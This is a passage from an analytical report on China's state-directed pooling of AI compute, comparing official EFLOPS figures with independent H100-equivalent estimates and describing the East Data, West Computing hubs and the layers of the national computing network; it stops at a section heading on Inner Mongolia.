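# China's state-directed pooling of computing power and the mobilisation of its AI capacity

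## What does it mean to mobilise AI capacity, and who directs it in China?

China's government is trying to join the country's data centres into one system, the national integrated computing power network, so that a company in Shanghai could run an AI job on any free machines, including those in Inner Mongolia or Gansu. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, launched the effort in 2021, according to *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a brief from the Berlin think tank MERICS. In April 2026 the leadership classed the network as basic national infrastructure alongside five others, including water and the power grid, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). Officials also subsidise firms that rent computing power and push data centres towards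 Chinese chips. These measures raise the question of whether a state that directs resources can bring unused AI capacity into service faster than firms pursuing profit.

The question matters largely because the United States leads in AI. Chinese models trail the best US ones by about seven months, according to a comparison by the research group Epoch AI cited in BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a Bank of Finland review. The hardware gap looks far wider. OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese AI industry, according to one estimate cited in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*. A leading developer keeps such an advantage only while followers cannot scale up quickly. The lead might not last if Beijing could switch on a large reserve of idle machines within months, but the reserve would add little usable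 capacity if the machines are idle because no AI lab can make good use of them.

### Measuring compute

Compute is the processing power of the chips that train and run AI models. Training means making a model from data, with thousands of chips adjusting the model's internal numbers over weeks or months. These chips must be fast and constantly exchange data with one another. Inference means running the finished model for users. Separate machines can answer separate requests, and the speed depends heavily on how quickly a chip can read its own memory.

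Chinese officials measure compute in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second, or 1,000 PFLOPS. The official figures usually refer to 16-bit arithmetic, which is the basis *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives for the 2025 total. According to official figures, China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI compute in June 2026.

Foreign analysts more often use the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which is a chip's peak speed divided by that of one H100, a widely used AI chip from the US firm Nvidia. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, applies this measure to the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to stay within US export rules. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, each with about 15 percent of an H100's peak speed, for a total of roughly 225,000 H100e. ChinaTalk uses 8-bit speeds, which is one reason its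 totals should not be compared directly with the official EFLOPS figures.

The H20 also shows the limits of measuring compute in H100 equivalents. It counts for less than a sixth of an H100, yet it has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk judges it arguably better at inference. A total doesn't show whether the chips are in one data hall or spread across many. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China already has enough compute to build frontier AI, because AI work runs in parallel and a buyer can make up for slow chips with more of them. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that a single aggregate figure is an incomplete measure. Whether more chips can compensate for worse ones depends on the job and on how the chips are connected.

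Utilisation is the share of installed compute in use, but a chip may count as "in use" because a customer has rented it for the year or because it is calculating at this moment. A utilisation figure therefore means little without knowing what it measures, which chips it covers and over what period. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, for example, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), cites a "cloud utilization rate" of about 28 percent in China against roughly 60 percent in the United States. She attributes the gap to state firms and agencies that keep their own servers instead of renting from cloud companies. The rate therefore measures how far organisations have moved to the cloud, and does not imply that 72 percent of Chinese chips are idle.

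### Latent and mobilised capacity

Latent AI capacity consists of chips, power, factories, money and people that exist but do not yet serve advanced AI work. For example, a new data centre in a western province might have a thousand AI chips and a power supply but no customers. Its full peak speed counts towards the province's installed compute, although nobody is using it to train or run a model. The capacity is mobilised once a lab rents the chips and uses them for either purpose. This requires a buyer, an acceptable price, software that works on those particular chips and a fast enough connection. Paying customers may also use the chips for other work. Xiao Hongwei of the State Information Center, a government research body, told Xinhua that the network would serve film rendering as well as the training of large models. Rendering jobs can keep a data centre's utilisation high without contributing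 to advanced AI.

China has built many data centres that risked standing empty. *China sees glut of AI data centres* (Pan, 2024) cited a government-backed think tank's count of more than 250 data centres finished or under construction by June 2024. Local governments, state telecom companies and private investors were funding them, but demand was weak and the processors often did not match what customers needed. In May 2026, however, Alibaba's chief executive said that nearly all of the company's server cards were in use, according to GMT Eight's *Tencent and Alibaba Accelerate AI Spending* (2026).

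Demand grew enormously in the nineteen months between those two reports. China's daily use of tokens, the small units of text that models process, rose from around 100 billion at the start of 2024 to about 140 trillion in March 2026, according to an official figure repeated by BOFIT. Some of the capacity that was idle in 2024 has surely come into use. But *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026), an explainer in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, still describes western China as having abundant machines and relatively little demand, and quotes a telecom manager in Hubei on bringing idle capacity under unified management. Leading firms can be short of computing power while there is a surplus elsewhere, and the state's case for stepping in rests on that mismatch.

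Mobilisation can also draw on unused electricity. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, points out that the largest data centre clusters are in the regions that waste the most wind and solar power, and interprets the latest energy plan as an attempt to use the surplus for computing. The state can clearly turn land and power into installed chips. Qingyang, in Gansu, had no large server halls when the government chose it as a national hub in 2021, and by the end of 2025 it had more than 110,000 PFLOPS of computing power, according to People's Daily. Installed chips are not necessarily in use, however, and although the newspaper describes server cabinets there running at full capacity, it gives no utilisation rate.

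### Four acts called "pooling"

Officials and commentators often describe the network as pooling the country's compute. "Pooling" can refer to at least four different acts, which vary widely in difficulty.

Counting computing capacity is the easiest part of mobilising it. Pengcheng Laboratory, a government lab in Shenzhen, runs a test platform that displays live data on machines around the country. By June 2026 it covered 1.37 million PFLOPS, about 72 percent of China's AI compute, according to figures in People's Daily. Deng Qing, a director at the laboratory, called monitoring a prerequisite for scheduling. But seeing an idle data hall in Ningxia does not give an official in Beijing the right, or the technical means, to run a job there.

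A common market goes further by letting owners list their machines for customers to rent. The marketplace of a national computing service platform has drawn more than 10,000 business users and over 200 service providers, according to Xinhua. That is small for a country with more than 7,000 compute providers, a figure from CAICT's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (2026), a study by the industry ministry's think tank on how to link the country's compute. A market may find customers for idle machines, but those customers still have to choose a site and make their jobs work there.

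With scheduling, a platform chooses where each job runs. Computing power cannot be transmitted like electricity, so the job has to be sent to the machines. CAICT breaks the process into four steps: the platform identifies what the task needs, matches it to a suitable group of machines, sends the data there, then runs the job and returns the result. Remote surgery needs a nearby site with almost no delay, while model training or film rendering can wait for a distant one.

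Scheduling also requires owners to give up some control, and the obstacles are as much institutional as technical. Local governments have built their own platforms with incompatible interfaces, and China Mobile and China Telecom have each built another. CAICT describes the result as a set of regional "blocks" and industry "strips", and users still struggle to find machines with the right location, cost and performance. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling product, told People's Daily that whether a single scheduling authority is even needed has yet to be settled in practice.

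Training one model across several sites is much harder than ordinary scheduling, which can place a whole job at one site. The chips at every site must keep exchanging updates to the same model, so a slow or unreliable link can hold up all of them. In January 2026, CAICT judged this work to be complex, costly and still at the stage of short-distance trials.

People easily confuse these acts. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) describes the network's platform as "connected to" about 70 percent of the country's AI compute. The platform mainly monitors, but a reader could take the phrase to mean one giant machine. The draft technical standards separate the acts more clearly. SESEC's *China's National Integrated Computing Network Framework Takes Shape with Draft Standards* (2026), from a European standards office in China, lists twelve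 drafts, with separate documents for monitoring interfaces, scheduling, billing and matching buyers with sellers. None of the titles mentions joint training.

### Who directs and who pays

Political direction comes from above the ministries. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, toured computing sites in May 2026 and called for stronger top-level design of the national integrated computing network, according to iChongqing's *Chinese Vice Premier Calls for Accelerating National Integrated Computing Network* (2026). Central guidelines issued in the autumn list the network again, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026).

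The NDRC turns that direction into plans. In June 2026, a spokesperson said that market forces would play the decisive role while the commission coordinated and gave guidance (Zhang, 2026, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*). The National Data Administration, a newer agency under the NDRC, coordinates data infrastructure and is building the platform for monitoring and scheduling. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates the telecom companies and sets numerical goals. It led the 2023 *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which set compute targets for each year to 2025.

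These mandates overlap. MIIT plans to interconnect computing resources first, then form a network, and build the market alongside. The national platform that CAICT describes under this programme had connected 136 providers and 117 EFLOPS by December 2025, while the data administration is pursuing its own platform. The agencies issue some documents jointly, but MERICS warned early on that bureaucratic infighting could fragment the project and waste money.

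Three state telecom companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, do much of the building. China Mobile plans to spend 37.8 billion yuan on computing networks in 2026, and Unicom about 35 percent of a budget of roughly 50 billion, according to Ning (2026), in *China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power*. China Telecom spent about a quarter of its 80.4 billion yuan budget on computing in 2025 and is increasing that share as its budget shrinks, Caixin Global (2026) reported. Together, the three companies' computing spending comes to about 75 billion yuan a year, or about $11 billion. They report about 228 EFLOPS between them, some of it leased, or around an eighth of the official national total for March 2026.

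Local governments supply subsidies and often the initial enthusiasm. According to Tao, more than 30 cities were developing AI computing centres in late 2025, and the central government encouraged building moderately ahead of demand. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for the industry, including 50 million in vouchers that help firms pay for compute, and has set up a 3 billion yuan investment fund, according to Lian (2026). Beijing has sent local governments mixed signals. The head of the data administration had already warned them against "blind and disorderly" construction, and Schaefer reads the five-year plan of March 2026 as an attempt to take back control over where capacity goes. She argues that the state can do little more to speed up chip research but can directly cut waste in infrastructure.

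Private firms run most of the AI services that people use, and their budgets are now much larger than those of the telecom companies. Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, largely in cloud computing and data centres, and Tencent invested 53 billion in the second quarter alone, according to BOFIT. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was discussing spending as much as $70 billion in 2026, mostly out of its own profits, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026). DeepSeek gives its models away and competes on doing more with scarce chips, which Charles Sun of Yale, in the same DigiChina forum, calls a commercial bet that happens to suit the state. In his view, Beijing uses subsidies and public contracts to make the choices it prefers cheaper for firms, rather than telling them which models to build or which chips to adopt.

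The national plan looks smaller beside these sums. Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a five-year, 2 trillion yuan programme, with state telecom companies operating most of the data centres. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traces the figure to January 2025, when officials projected how much total investment new data infrastructure would attract. The total works out at about $60 billion a year, less than ByteDance alone was considering. It is unclear whose money this would be. A projection of total investment would normally include private spending, but the trade publication Capacity describes the plan as putting China Mobile and China Telecom at the centre of the country's AI infrastructure.

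Bank of America expected government to account for up to 400 billion yuan of China's AI capital spending in 2025 and the big internet companies for up to 172 billion, according to Fintech News Hong Kong. The forecast doesn't separate central from local government, but local governments do most of China's public spending, so it fits the view that the centre sets targets and others pay. It fits much less well with the idea that private firms have always led. If ByteDance spends anything like the sum under discussion, their lead began in 2026.

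These totals also make public and private investment look more separate than they are. Ma suggests that Chinese technology companies may spend so much less than American ones partly because they rely on state-backed data centres as much as on their own. When Alibaba rents data-centre space that a state company built, public investment supports private AI work, so neither side can claim sole credit for the capacity.

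## How much AI compute does China have?

This spending has given China roughly 2 to 3 million H100e of AI chips at home, and its companies may rent another million abroad. The official count reached 2,592 EFLOPS, or about 2.6 million H100e, at the end of September 2026. The most detailed independent count is about 1.8 million H100e in the country at the end of 2025, fairly close to the official figure for that date. The sources disagree more about how fast the total has grown, which matters for judging what the state's programme has achieved.

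### The official series

MIIT regularly publishes a national total for "intelligent computing power", its term for the compute of AI chips. The total was 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 (Gu, *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*, 2025) and 2,185 EFLOPS a year later, up 177 percent (China Daily, *Nation's smart computing scale surges*, 2026). In September 2026 it was 2,592 EFLOPS, up 146 percent from a year earlier (Zhou and Zhao, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, 2026), which implies about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025.

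The Digital China Summit (2025) put China's intelligent computing capacity at 748 EFLOPS for the first quarter of 2025. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the National Data Administration's figure of 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of that year, and Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reports 1,882 EFLOPS for March 2026.

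| Date | Official AI compute (EFLOPS) | Converted at 16-bit precision (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | 0.76 |
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 (implied) | 1.07 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 |

Dividing 2,185 EFLOPS by the H100's peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit calculations per second gives about 2.2 million H100e. This assumes that every data centre reported 16-bit speeds, as Tao says of the June 2025 figure and Lian of the June 2026 figure. It also assumes that they reported ordinary peak speeds. Nvidia advertises a second set of speeds, twice as high, which its chips reach only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros arranged in a set pattern. If every data centre had reported these higher speeds, 2,185 EFLOPS would equal only about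 1.1 million H100e.

ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both use 8-bit speeds to convert chips into H100 equivalents. Using 16-bit speeds would change the result little, because most of the chips, like the H100, run 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit. Precision matters far more in the raw official total, where an operator that reported 8-bit speeds instead of 16-bit ones would double its contribution.

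At the start of the series, the figure for AI computing power jumps from 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 to 748 three months later, probably because of a change in the numerical precision used to measure it. The ministry then put China's total computing power at the end of 2024 at 280 EFLOPS, including the 90 for AI, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Those numbers fit the ministry's 2023 action plan (translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre), which aimed for more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, with AI making up 35 percent.

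The eightfold rise in China's reported AI compute in one quarter almost certainly came from a change in how the ministry measured it, probably from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. The market research firm IDC had already put the 2024 figure at 725 EFLOPS, as Gu reported. The old and new measures then got mixed up. The summit's report said the 748 EFLOPS was 35 percent of the country's total, which would make that total more than 2,100 EFLOPS, over seven times what the ministry had just announced. Any growth rate calculated from the 90 EFLOPS figure is therefore meaningless. The official total also can't be compared with the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, which uses a more demanding kind of calculation, as South China Morning Post's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) points out.

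China still has two official counts of its AI compute. Hu Jianbo, head of the National Institute of Data Development, put it at 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS) in June 2026, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). That is about 10 percent above the ministry's figure for the same date.

### Counting the chips

ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated China's supply by adding up the chips it had obtained through four channels, roughly to the end of 2025, and converting each type to H100 equivalents (H100e). The estimate does not rely on official statistics.

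| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Only the first three channels put chips inside China, about 1.8 million H100e in total. The remaining chips are in foreign data centres, many in Southeast Asia. Chinese labs can use them, but the NDRC can't schedule them and the US government could restrict access to them. The relevant total for a programme that pools domestic machines is therefore about 1.8 million H100e.

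Legal imports are the most reliable part of the count because Nvidia and AMD, as public companies, disclose much about their sales in their filings. H20s make up nearly half of these imports. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e made in China. ChinaTalk has reasonable confidence in the number of Chinese chips but much less in their advertised speeds, so the 904,000 figure may overstate their actual computing power.

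The smuggling figure is much less certain. Zakaria simulated thousands of random values for each uncertain input, and adding a single newly reported case raised his central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. He also counted each of the 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 as an H100, although the study that supplied the number assumed about a third were older, slower A100s.

Remote access is the largest and least certain channel. Zakaria based his estimate on known projects, above all a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the US firm Oracle, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. Cloud companies could resolve the uncertainty, but they do not publish how much compute Chinese customers rent, if they track it at all, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*.

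### Working back from demand

ChinaTalk published a second estimate the next day, by Nick Corvino, based on the work that China's AI systems do. He estimated that all inference, from chatbots and business software to recommendations and surveillance, requires 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Because inference chips sit partly idle at night and between requests, he divided by a utilisation rate of 55 percent to get an installed base of about 431,000 H100e.

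For training, Corvino started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. He added 50 percent for suspected underreporting and scaled the result up to cover about twenty labs and state bodies, with allowances for research, video and image models. The total was 298 million H100e-hours a year. A chip that trains for four months a year at 80 percent utilisation supplies 2,336 hours, so China would need about 128,000 H100e for training. Inference and training together require roughly 558,000 H100e.

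The last step multiplies this number by five. Corvino assumed that only 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are at work at any moment, since many are in transit, newly installed or waiting for the next training run:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

At 10 percent utilisation the answer would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million. ChinaTalk based its rate on conversations and commonly quoted ranges, not on a direct measurement. The ministry publishes a utilisation rate, which was 71.4 percent in June 2026 according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026), but it covers data-centre racks of all kinds and doesn't measure how heavily AI chips are used.

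ChinaTalk was somewhat encouraged that both methods gave about 2.8 million. The two analysts did not share their numbers beforehand, but the agreement is still weak evidence, because almost any utilisation rate that Corvino considered plausible would have given a total within the supply estimate's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

The two totals also cover different chips. Corvino's 20 percent applies to chips China has bought, while more than a third of Zakaria's total is chips that Chinese companies rent. Corvino's 558,000 would be 31 percent of the 1.8 million H100e inside China.

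His last step also appears to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for requests or for the next training run. By his figures, only about 271,000 H100e are busy on average, 237,000 on inference and 34,000 on training. If those are 20 percent of the fleet, the fleet is about 1.4 million H100e. The demand estimate is useful mainly for showing how little compute China's AI services seemed to need at the time, compared with what the country had bought.

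### Five percent or an eighth?

ChinaTalk says China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. Both can be right because ChinaTalk counts the chips Chinese companies can use, while Epoch AI counts those they legally own.

ChinaTalk's estimate of China's share of world AI compute is higher than Epoch AI's because it includes more groups of chips. Epoch AI counts legal imports and Huawei chips, which by ChinaTalk's figures come to about 1.2 million H100e, or 6 percent of a world total of 20 million. Adding chips from other Chinese chipmakers raises the share to 7 percent, smuggled chips raise it to 9 percent, and chips rented abroad raise it to 14 percent. According to its documentation, Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns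 them, so a chip that ByteDance rents from Oracle counts as American in Epoch AI's estimate and Chinese in ChinaTalk's.

China's share of the world's AI compute, measured by ownership, has been falling. Chinese companies kept buying chips, but American companies bought far more. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle raised their combined share from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. Google alone held the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips.

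Smuggling could narrow the gap somewhat. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these. The rest depends on the share of smuggling that is detected, which the model allows to range from 10 to 80 percent. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with this one raises the total inside China to about 2 million H100e, or 10 percent of the world's compute.

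In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips had gone since 2022. Its *Geopolitics of AI* put about 10 percent of the compute in China, including chips made there, and 72 percent in the United States.

Some sources also cite an older figure of 15 percent from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compares known AI clusters and gives the United States about 75 percent. The 15 percent is China's share of the clusters in that dataset, so missing data on either country can distort it. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese data as a lower bound because outsiders can verify so few of the country's systems.

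China's plans look modest on this scale. The ministry wants 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, about 9.9 million H100e, or twice what Google held at the end of 2025. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

### Did China really add 1,400 EFLOPS in a year?

The official total rose by 1,397 EFLOPS, or 1.4 million H100e, between June 2025 and June 2026. That increase is more than three-quarters of all the compute ChinaTalk counted inside China, which had taken about six years to accumulate.

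Independent figures for 2025 suggest a smaller increase than the official ones. Chinese firms delivered 1.65 million AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The Chinese chips in ChinaTalk's count average 0.37 H100e each, so these deliveries come to about 610,000 H100e. Smuggling added 312,000 H100e by ChinaTalk's estimate or 480,000 by Epoch AI's, and the last legal H20s added at most 220,000. The year's additions total 0.9 to 1.3 million H100e, which leaves 100,000 to 500,000 of the official rise unexplained. The periods differ by six months, and growing Chinese output could explain some of the difference.

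Money was probably not the obstacle. In the south-western province of Guizhou, computing power nearly tripled in 2025 to more than 150 EFLOPS, over 90 percent of it for AI, and investment in computing facilities exceeded 22 billion yuan (China Daily, 2026). That is around $31,000 per H100e. At the same price, the national increase would cost about 310 billion yuan, well within Bank of America's forecast for China's AI spending in 2025.

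Numerical precision doesn't seem to explain the discrepancy either, since both June figures are nominally for 16-bit arithmetic. The uneven growth of the official total is a better clue. It rose by only 40 EFLOPS in the second quarter of 2025 but by about 536 in the fourth, almost as much compute as Chinese chipmakers delivered all year. The December figure comes from the data administration, whose count later ran 10 percent above the ministry's, but a gap of that size would account for only about 140 of the 536 EFLOPS.

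The official count was probably too low in mid-2025 and then caught up. By December it had reached 1.6 million H100e, slightly below ChinaTalk's 1.8 million. Some of the increase may have come from data centres switching on chips they had bought months earlier, which independent counts include once they are sold. Better records may also have contributed. The data administration's platform was monitoring 1,129 facilities by the end of 2025, and in September 2026 the ministry announced that coordinated monitoring covered the whole country. The officially reported number of standard server racks also rose from 10.85 million to 13.73 million in the second half of 2025. The announcements present all of this as new capacity, so it is an inference that wider coverage contributed.

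Evidence from 2026 gives little reason to think the ministry's current total is inflated. Epoch AI found that world AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, it would have risen from 20 million H100e in late 2025 to about 32 million by June 2026. If China still had 10 percent of the world total, it would have held 3.2 million, a million more than the ministry reported.

Smuggling may also be larger than the earlier estimates allowed. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Allowing for servers and cooling, that much power could run between 1 and 2 million H100e, depending on the mix of chips. Selling such chips is legal inside China, so their owners may well include them in the official count.

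An undercount in 2025 would mean that China's compute has grown much more slowly than the official figures show. The official rise of 177 percent is slightly faster than the world's growth over a similar period. But if China had about 1.25 million H100e in June 2025, as the independent counts suggest, its compute less than doubled in the following year, and China fell further behind.

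## What are East Data, West Computing and the national computing network?

Under the East Data, West Computing programme, China's central government chose eight regions as national computing hubs. They held more than 80 percent of the country's AI compute in March 2026, according to *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026). The national computing network is the harder project of connecting the hubs. Construction has been fast, but there is much less evidence that computing work now moves between sites.

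### From a hub plan to a national network

Most of China's customers for computing are in the eastern provinces, where land and power are expensive. The west has plenty of both but few customers. China had faced similar mismatches before, and from the early 2000s it built national projects to carry water north and electricity and gas east. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study for the Estonian think tank ICDS, treats East Data, West Computing as the fourth project of this kind. The NDRC published the idea in March 2020, and a pilot began in Gansu that September. The NDRC set out its plan for computing hubs in May 2021. On 17 February 2022 the government launched construction of eight hubs and ten clusters of data centres.

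The 2021 plan placed four hubs around big cities and four in western regions with abundant clean energy, according to *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a report by Strider, a US intelligence firm, and SCSP, a US policy group. The plan therefore did more than send eastern data west, despite its name. The western hubs would take work that doesn't need an instant reply, along with most of the largest data centres. Guidelines issued in 2023 required the hubs to take 60 percent of all new compute and called for "rigid implementation". Strider and SCSP interpret this firmer tone as a sign that some builders had not complied with the plan.

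The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 pairs the network with a "multi-tier" system of computing sites, including smaller ones close to users. In April 2026, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, decided to treat computing as basic infrastructure, Xinhua reported. The six networks cover computing, water, power, communications, underground pipelines and logistics.

The six networks are also an economic stimulus. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) links the planned investment to efforts to expand domestic demand and stabilise growth. Beijing therefore has a reason to build data centres regardless of how much computing its AI companies need.

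### Hubs, clusters and power zones

A hub is a region that coordinates its data centres, and a cluster is the specific area within it where the big sites go.

| Hub | Clusters | Type in the 2021 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Eastern |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | Eastern |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | Eastern |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | Eastern |
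| Guizhou | Gui'an | Western |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Western |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Western |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Western |

Chengdu and Chongqing are far inland, but the planners grouped them with the east because local demand is high. This grouping affects how to read the 80 percent figure, which is easy to mistake for the west's share of compute. Guizhou, Qingyang and Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, together reported roughly 365 EFLOPS of AI compute at the end of 2025, about 23 percent of the national total. Including Ningxia and the rest of Inner Mongolia would raise that share, and local governments may not all measure compute at the same numerical precision. Even so, the hubs near big cities probably hold at least as much AI compute as the western ones.

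Officials now describe the layout as "8+10+3". The 3 refers to zones for coordinating computing with electricity, which neither the NDRC nor Xinhua names in its description. The idea is to plan data centres and power supply together. At a briefing in June 2026, the NDRC explained that a project might combine its own generation, storage and computing load, or take solar power over a direct line and buy wind power on a long contract. The commission also admitted that planning and pricing still obstruct this coordination.

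### Which jobs can go to a distant site?

The first constraint is latency, the delay before data sent to a machine arrives. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so investment cannot make a distant site as responsive as a near one. But an extra 20 milliseconds hardly matters for a chatbot when the full answer takes several seconds, and it matters even less for training a model, provided the whole job runs at one site.

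The second constraint is the volume of data. A line that carries one gigabit per second can move at most about 10.8 terabytes a day, so a 100-terabyte dataset would take more than nine days. Such a line costs about 160,000 yuan a month, according to Hanso, and can make up 75 percent of the total cost of some computing tasks. Distant sites are therefore best suited to jobs that do a lot of calculation on relatively little data. The text for training a language model may come to tens of terabytes, which can be sent across the country once and then processed by thousands of chips for weeks. Live video from thousands of cameras is a poor fit because it would fill the line continuously.

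The 2023 guidelines encouraged operators to move both training and inference west. The current design keeps more work close to users, with national hubs for large jobs, regional centres below them and small "edge" sites in cities. For example, Wang and Wu give the latency of China Mobile's Hubei branch as 1 millisecond within a city, 5 across the province and 10 between Wuhan and the eight hubs. A hospital in the province uses an AI system that assesses a CT scan in under ten seconds.

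Companies in Beijing can also use data centres in Langfang, which is much nearer than Inner Mongolia. According to Xinhua, the city is about an hour's drive from Beijing and has 36 data centres, which serve companies including Huawei and the retailer JD.com and handle work that needs real-time responses.

### How the layers fit together

The data centres form the bottom layer, and construction continues at most of the hubs. CCTV reported that a new site in Qingyang with more than 12,000 server racks was close to full operation in autumn 2026. Builders in Zhongwei were preparing to work through the winter to meet a sharp rise in orders.

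By the end of 2025, according to the NDRC, builders had laid 145 trunk cables around the hubs, and latency between hubs and from every province to the hubs had fallen below 20 milliseconds. A ministry plan had set that latency target in July 2021. The fastest hub, Chengdu-Chongqing, reaches the others in 12.4 milliseconds, according to 环球网, a state-run news site.

A low-latency link can still be expensive or have limited capacity. Hanso describes data from Qingyang travelling west to Lanzhou, then south-east to Xi'an, before heading for the coast. The NDRC says it will moderately expand direct lines between hubs.

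The data administration and the industry ministry each have a platform for the monitoring layer, which sits above the links. CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, said in September 2026 that the focus of policy had moved from construction to whether users can find, schedule and use the machines.

The scheduling layer is meant to make that possible. The ministry's design has one national node, regional nodes and industry nodes. According to the official construction plan, each node is a group of six software systems rather than a data centre. An owner registers its machines through the node's service centre, and an identification system gives them a standard code. Another system connects to the owner's software so that the node can track and manage the machines. When a customer submits a job, a selection system recommends machines and a route for the data, and the service centre dispatches the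 work. The last two systems handle monitoring and security.

The design covers only what the ministry calls "public" compute, which appears to mean capacity that owners offer to outside customers. If so, clusters that Alibaba or ByteDance keep for their own models would stay outside the network unless the companies chose to offer them. Under its interconnection action plan, the ministry aims to link the public compute of leading providers by the end of 2026 and most of the country's public compute by 2028.

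The top layer is the marketplace, where the ministry's platform lists more than 2,000 computing products and over 300 large models. Buyers also need a common unit to compare offers. In June 2026 the chairman of DataCanvas, a private supplier, told China Securities Journal that the company sells compute by the "degree", the everyday Chinese word for a kilowatt-hour, at 18 yuan each. One degree is an hour of computing at 312 trillion calculations per second, the rated speed of a single Nvidia A100. Customers pay for the computing they use instead of renting a machine by the month.

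### What do the mid-2026 figures measure?

By mid-2026 China had more than 70 transmission corridors between hubs and key regions and had approved 17 regional nodes, according to Xinhua. The national platform was also connecting to platforms in 31 provincial-level regions. These figures show that the programme has spread across the country, but they are weak evidence of how well it works.

The official announcements do not give the share of computing hours that run in a different region from the customer, or the share that the platform itself placed there. Those figures would be more telling than the counts of corridors, nodes and regions. The number of corridors does not show how much data they can carry or do carry, and an approved node may not schedule any jobs. Thirty-one is the number of provincial-level regions in mainland China, and Xinhua describes the platform as "steadily connecting"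 them, which suggests that the work is unfinished.

The available evidence suggests that, at least until recently, little computing moved from east to west. In 2025 a Beijing telecom association found that many western data centres mostly stored data, which analysts nicknamed "East Data, West Storage". Hanso reports that the association also found that some eastern jobs could not run in the west at all. The software might be incompatible, or a job written for AI chips might be sent to a site with only ordinary processors.

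Official statements from 2026 also suggest that the scheduling system is unfinished. The NDRC said in June that the technology and procedures for monitoring and scheduling still needed breakthroughs. According to the business news service Yicai, a joint plan issued in November by the industry ministry and two other agencies still listed a unified national monitoring and scheduling platform as something to build, two months after the ministry had announced nationwide monitoring.

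However, low traffic through the platform would not prove that work stays in the east, because a company that builds or rents its own data centre in the west can send jobs there without any national scheduler. Inner Mongolia has attracted many such companies.

### Inner Mongolia
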